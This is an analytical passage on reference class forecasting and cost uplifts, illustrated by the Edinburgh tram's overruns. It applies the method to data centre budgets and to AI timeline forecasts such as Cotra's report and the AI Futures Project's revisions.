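The price of computation fits its reference class best, because there are decades of data on chips. Algorithmic efficiency fits less well, because its measured growth depends on the task and on which older model researchers use for comparison. Farmer and Lafond describe a similar problem with television sets, which improved so much that they lack the fixed unit a cost trend needs, such as a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Still, the solar record is a reason not to assume low limits on progress without evidence for them.

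AI spending resembles the spread of a new technology more than the budget of a single project. Energy modellers underestimated how quickly solar power would spread, and it has grown by 44% a year for 30 years. But nuclear power grew about as fast in the 1970s and then levelled off. A forecaster who extrapolated its early growth would have predicted far too many reactors, and one who extrapolates the growth in AI spending could overestimate it in the same way.

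Past construction overruns are relevant to estimates of how much data centres will cost to build and when they will open. They should not be applied to the whole forecast, because falling chip prices and algorithmic progress are not construction projects.

No group of past cases is a good match for estimates of the compute that transformative AI would require. Fusion comes closest, since researchers in both fields are trying to reach a threshold that nobody has reached in a practical machine. But fusion researchers could calculate the temperature and density they needed long before they could achieve them, and nobody has a comparable theory for transformative AI. The fusion record is a reason to give more probability to very high compute requirements, but not a basis for raising an estimate by a particular percentage. A forecaster who used the Human Genome Project as the comparison would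 not raise the estimate at all.

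## Correcting a forecast with past results, step by step

Reference class forecasting is the formal version of the outside view. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky laid its foundations in 1979, and Flyvbjerg turned it into a procedure for planners in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006).

Kahneman was on a team writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. The members guessed that the work would take 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then tried to remember similar teams at the same stage. About 40% had given up, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this when making the first guess but had not used it. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

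### The procedure and the British uplifts

The forecaster first picks a class of finished projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, consider 20 to 30 projects enough to start with. Next, the forecaster works out how far each project overran, which gives a distribution of past errors. Let F(u) be the share of projects whose overrun was at most u. A client who accepts a risk r of going over budget needs the uplift u for which

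F(u) = 1 − r

and sets the budget at the original estimate × (1 + u). Nobody has to predict what will go wrong with the new project, because the past overruns already include whatever went wrong before.

Britain's Department for Transport adopted the method in August 2004 and required local authorities to apply these uplifts when they asked for money.

| Type of project | Uplift for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Uplift for an 80% chance |
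|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |

A motorway estimated at £100 million would therefore get a budget of £115 million or £132 million. Flyvbjerg recommends the lower figure for a funder with many projects, who can use savings on one to pay for overruns on another, and the higher one for a client with a single project and no other money. Managers may use a smaller uplift only if they have evidence that they estimate costs better than the people who planned the projects in the class.

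### The Edinburgh tram

The new uplifts were first used in October 2004, when the engineering firm Arup reviewed the plans for Edinburgh's tram Line 2 for a committee of the Scottish Parliament. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Arup applied the rail uplifts to the base cost and got £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. It warned that even these figures were probably low, because the uplifts were meant for projects at the final decision to build and Line 2 had not reached that stage.

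The city then planned a different route, from the airport to Newhaven on the coast. In 2005 the project team cut the uplift, its allowance for optimism, from 44% to 24%, arguing that it was making progress in managing 237 risks it had identified. The 44% was itself a favourable choice. The team had classed the tram as standard civil engineering, a group that contained only three projects in the study it used, all of them roads. In 2006 it dropped the uplift and relied on its own simulation of the risks. By December 2007 the budget was £498.1 million, including a contingency that the team thought had a 90% chance of being enough. The contingency was 15% of construction costs, whereas the 2004 rail data implied an uplift of about 70% for that level of confidence.

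The tram opened in May 2014, three years late, at a cost of £776 million. The line stopped at York Place, well short of Newhaven. Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the overrun at 52% after inflation.

The Edinburgh tram cost £776 million. A 57% uplift is meant to give an 80% chance of staying within budget. Adding it to the whole budget of £498.1 million gives £782 million, which would only just have covered the cost. Adding it to the base cost of £449 million, as Arup had done for Line 2, gives £705 million, which is £71 million too little. The first calculation fits the rail data better, because those data measure overruns from the approved budget. But the £776 million paid for a shorter line than planned, so even £782 million might not have been enough for the full one.

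The team's schedule forecast was worse than its budget forecast. The team planned for about 39 months of construction and was again 90% confident that any delay would be no more than 21 days. British guidance at the time had a separate uplift for construction time, of up to 25% for unusual civil engineering. The full 25% would have added about ten months, far less than the actual delay of three years.

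### Does the method make estimates more accurate?

The method had no track record on real projects when Britain adopted it. Flyvbjerg had reviewed several hundred transport forecasts and found that none used it. The supporting evidence came mostly from psychology. In one experiment, new college students expected on average to do better than 84% of their peers. Researchers first asked a second group about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and that group's average expectation was 20% lower. The second group was still overconfident, and rating oneself is a much simpler task than estimating the cost of a railway.

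The transport data give a rough upper limit on how much the method could help. An uplift adds the same percentage to every estimate in the class, so it removes the average error but leaves the scatter around it. If the average overrun is b and its standard deviation is s, the typical (root-mean-square) error is √(b² + s²) before the correction and s after it.

| Type of project | Average overrun | Standard deviation | Typical error before | Typical error after | Reduction |
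|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 45% | 38% | 59% | 38% | 35% |
| Roads | 20% | 30% | 36% | 30% | 17% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% | 62% | 71% | 62% | 12% |

These reductions are upper limits, because the uplift was calculated from the same projects it was tested on. Correcting for the average overrun would help rail planners considerably but tunnel planners hardly at all. New projects may also differ from old ones. Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that overruns in a larger, more recent set of rail projects were lower at the 40th percentile and higher at the 80th than in the 2004 data, so a client who wanted 80% certainty had been using too small an uplift.

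Critics have focused on how the reference class is chosen. Mariani, Cellerino and colleagues review the objections in *The C-BA method* and propose an alternative that sorts projects by machine learning. They cite Themsen's 2019 case study of an infrastructure project, in which experts relied on their own biased judgement to select the class. They also cite a 2024 study by Zani and colleagues, who found that when the class was not specific enough, reference class forecasting became the worst of the methods for setting a contingency. Locatelli (2018), in *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?*, thinks the method can't be applied to nuclear plants with radically different designs. For plants that differ less, he suggests comparing construction times instead of costs, because times need no adjustment for inflation, exchange rates or financing.

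The Edinburgh tram case supports Themsen's criticism, since the team moved the tram into a reference class of road projects. Flyvbjerg's claim that the method bypasses human bias is therefore too strong, because people still choose the class, and those who want a low estimate can look for a class that produces one.

Planners can also cancel out the uplift by lowering their estimate in advance. If they know a reviewer will add 57%, they can cut the estimate by 36% and end up with the original figure, because 0.64 × 1.57 is about 1. Projects will overrun these lowered estimates by more, so the next set of uplifts will be larger and planners will be more tempted to cut. Flyvbjerg accepts that the method has little potential where planners misstate costs on purpose, unless independent reviewers check their work and someone penalises misleading forecasts. Even when planners are honest, builders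 tend to spend a reserve simply because it exists.

### Correcting a data centre's budget

Suppose a developer plans a one-gigawatt data centre with $10 billion for the buildings and power equipment and $40 billion for chips. Few sites of this size have opened, so the developer has to borrow a class from another industry. With the rail uplift for 80% certainty, the buildings cost

$10 billion × 1.57 = $15.7 billion

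and the total rises from $50 billion to $55.7 billion, or by 11.4%. The uplift applies only to the buildings, because railway budgets show nothing about the price of chips. If every developer's costs rose by this much, the formula from the first section would give a delay of

ln(1.114) / ln(10.7) ≈ 0.046 years

or about half a month, when effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year. The table repeats the calculation with the road uplift and with the 202% uplift that analysts derived from nuclear projects for the Swiss waste store. All three are for 80% certainty.

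| Class for the buildings | Cost of the buildings | Increase in the total | Delay at 10.7-fold growth | Delay at 3.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | $13.2 billion | 6% | 0.3 months | 0.6 months |
| Rail | $15.7 billion | 11% | 0.5 months | 1.0 month |
| Nuclear projects | $30.2 billion | 40% | 1.7 months | 3.2 months |

The choice of reference class matters much more to the developer than to someone forecasting AI. The developer's extra cost ranges from $3 billion to $20 billion depending on the class, but even the nuclear class delays the forecast date by only a few months.

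The schedule needs its own correction, because correcting only the budget would miss most of the risk of delay. If the developer expects to build the site in two years, the British uplift of 25% for construction time adds six months. A training run that could use no other site would then start up to six months late. That is about 11 times the delay that the rail uplift on cost produces at 10.7-fold growth.

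### Correcting a forecast date with megaproject delays

Cotra's 2020 report put the median date for transformative AI at 2050, 30 years after the report. The table shows how that date changes when a forecaster applies uplifts from construction to different parts of the forecast. In the first row, effective compute grows 2.4-fold a year, close to the rate Cotra assumed after 2025.

| What the forecaster increases | Uplift | Effect on the date |
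|---|---|---|
| Price of computation | 57% | 6 months later |
| Construction time of the last data centre (two years) | 25% | 6 months later |
| Whole 30-year wait | 25% | 7.5 years later |
| Whole 30-year wait, using a cost uplift | 57% | 17 years later |

The last row mistakenly applies the 57% to the wait. That figure is the average cost overrun for railways, and nothing in the rail data suggests that a wait grows by the same proportion. The mistake is easy to make, because someone who has read that megaprojects overrun by half may add half to any number in a forecast. Applying the 57% to the price of computation, as is correct, moves the date by six months.

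The third row at least uses an uplift for time, but it treats 30 years of progress in chips and algorithms as one construction job. Nobody was following a 30-year plan that could fall behind schedule, and the trends behind Cotra's date already include past delays. The second row is the most defensible use of the construction record, because it lengthens only the time spent building.

### Correcting it with the errors of earlier forecasts

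Earlier compute-based forecasts might seem a better reference class than railways. The next table gives the ratio of the actual wait to the forecast wait for each one, so a ratio below 1 means the milestone came earlier than forecast. Three of the milestones have not arrived, so their waits are projected from measured trends.

| Forecast | Made in | Forecast wait | Actual or projected wait | Ratio |
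|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 10^13 operations a second for $10 million | 1988 | 22 years | 16 years | 0.73 |
| Moravec, 10^13 for $1,000 | 1988 | 42 years | 29 years | 0.69 |
| Moravec, 10^14 for $1,000 | 1998 | 27 years | 27 years | 1.00 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, supercomputer trend | 2008 | 11 years | 24 years (projected) | 2.18 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, ordinary computer trend | 2008 | 34 years | 24 years (projected) | 0.71 |
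| Davidson, full automation | 2023 | 17 years | 12 years (projected) | 0.71 |

Multiplying Cotra's 30-year wait by the median ratio, 0.72, moves the date from 2050 to about 2042. The mean ratio is 1.00, which leaves the date at 2050, but that mean includes the forecast from the supercomputer trend, whose outcome nobody knows yet. Without that forecast, the mean drops to 0.77 and the date moves to 2043.

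The six cases also contain much less information than six independent ones would. Moravec made half of the forecasts, and two of his three depended on the switch to graphics chips. Sandberg and Bostrom's two forecasts have the same projected outcome. If n cases all have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With six cases and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.7. On a logarithmic scale, the average of the six ratios is −0.10 and their standard deviation is 0.45. With the equivalent of 1.7 cases, the standard error of the average is at least 0.35, more than three times the average itself. The data cannot show whether such forecasts tend to be early or late.

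The past cases show that errors can be large. A standard deviation of 0.45 corresponds to multiplying or dividing the wait by about 1.6, which turns a date of 2050 into a range from about 2039 to 2068. Correlation between the cases undermines the argument for shifting the forecast, but it is also a reason to widen the range further, because errors that all the cases share do not show up as differences between them.

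Cotra's published distribution was already wider than this, but mostly because of uncertainty about the compute requirement. The best use for the record of hardware forecasts is to set ranges for the inputs that Cotra fixed, such as the price of computation.

Forecasts over shorter periods have the same weakness, even when there are many of them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. These results suggest moving most forecasts earlier and company leaders' forecasts later. However, all the forecasts covered the same 18 months, so one unexpected burst of progress could explain why so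 many were wrong in the same direction.

### The AI Futures Project's adjustments

The AI Futures Project has corrected its own forecasts in public. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI advancing from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. If a scenario has an event in year D and progress runs at a fraction v of the expected pace, the corrected date is

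2025.25 + (D − 2025.25) / v

At a pace of 65%, the events of 2027 would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July the authors had revised the pace to about 75%, which gives mid-2027 to late 2028. This method uses the forecast's own record instead of other forecasts, and it gives a definite shift because the scenario contained many predictions that people could check early. But it assumes that progress will stay behind by the same proportion.

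Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, made a less precise correction in December 2025. The project's new model predicts when AI will reach Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is much narrower than transformative AI. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a median of late 2030. Lifland moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown limitations and mistakes in the model, and partly because a shortage of training data might slow progress. The adjustment lengthened the wait by about a third, more than the British uplift for construction time. Lifland also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

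The justification rested on one earlier case. According to the AI Futures Project, a previous model had predicted a similar milestone for December 2028, and Lifland had moved that date to 2030 for the same reason. Lifland later thought 2030 looked closer to the truth. But the milestone had not arrived, so Lifland was judging an old forecast by newer ones. An error inferred this way is weaker evidence than the final cost of a railway.

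| Forecast of Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|
| December 2025, model alone | Late 2030 |
| December 2025, with the margin | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | January 2030 |

New evidence soon cancelled the margin. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moves Lifland's median from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because the length of coding tasks AI could complete was growing faster than the forecasters had assumed. Lifland cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

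In August the project added two other methods of predicting the milestone, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on AI companies' revenue. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason for slightly more confidence, but the agreement was weak support because he had guessed the main settings for all three.

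Lifland still added time for unknown errors in August. Brendan Halstead, the third author, instead thought the model's forecast was overconfident. It gave a 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and Halstead reduced these to 60% and 80%. His change also moves probability to later dates, but it mainly reflects the possibility that the model is wrong. The August forecasts assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI development, so the adjustments did not account for regulation or a pause.

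In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by that month. All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, again assuming no deliberate slowdown. This harder milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

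If they are right, Lifland's margin moved the median in the wrong direction. The wide range did better, because in December 2025 Lifland had put the 10th percentile at mid-2027, which made arrival in 2027 fairly unlikely but did not rule it out. The November forecast could also be wrong. It relied heavily on one report about one company, and METR itself would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere between 1.3-fold and threefold.

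A margin for unknown errors makes sense for railways because hundreds of finished projects show which way the errors usually go. Lifland had no such record, and unknown mistakes in a model of AI progress can make its dates too late as easily as too early. The mistakes found in 2026 mostly made them too late.

### Double counting and fat tails

An uplift counts the same bias twice if the estimate already contains an allowance for it. To avoid this, British rail guidance reduces the uplift as planning advances, from 66% at the start to 6% once engineers are developing the design. From the fourth of the five stages, planners also add the average cost of the risks they have identified. Flyvbjerg and Budzier think the final 6% is too low.

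The Edinburgh team made the opposite mistake. It left out the 6% because it believed its own contingency was larger than the guidance required. Flyvbjerg and Budzier checked this using the figures for the whole planned network. The identified risks had an average cost of £38.6 million. Adding £34 million for the 6% uplift would have brought the total to £72.6 million, but the team had allowed only £51.6 million.

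Double counting in AI forecasts is most likely when someone combines corrections from different sources. A forecaster who replaces Cotra's growth rates with the faster measured ones has already corrected the main known error. If they then multiply the remaining wait by 0.72 because earlier forecasts were also too late, they correct part of that error again.

Fat tails cause a different problem, because an uplift chosen to give a 50% or 80% chance of staying within budget ignores how large the overruns are in the remaining cases. Locatelli cites a study of 245 large dams with a median overrun of 27% and an average of 96%. A government that plans 100 such dams at $1 billion each and adds the median overrun will budget $127 billion, but it should expect to spend $196 billion. Flyvbjerg's advice to use the 50% uplift for a large portfolio works for rail, where the median and average are close.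 For dams, the government needs to add the average overrun. For IT projects, whose median overrun is about zero, the 50% uplift would add almost nothing.

Higher certainty also requires a much larger budget. In a Pareto tail with exponent α, cutting the accepted risk to a tenth multiplies the required budget by 10^(1/α), which is 5.9 for the exponent of 1.3 from the IT data. A 5.9-fold error in the price of computation would delay the forecast date by only nine months at 10.7-fold annual growth, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the error. If the waiting time itself has a fat tail, the logarithm does not reduce the delay.

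Since 40% of the curriculum teams gave up, Kahneman's team had at most a 60% chance of finishing, judging by that record, however far its deadline was extended. A reference class that contains only finished projects omits the possibility of never finishing. Cotra's forecast allows for the possibility that transformative AI never arrives. Its probability of transformative AI is still just below 80% in 2100, so it gives no date this century to someone who wants 80% certainty.
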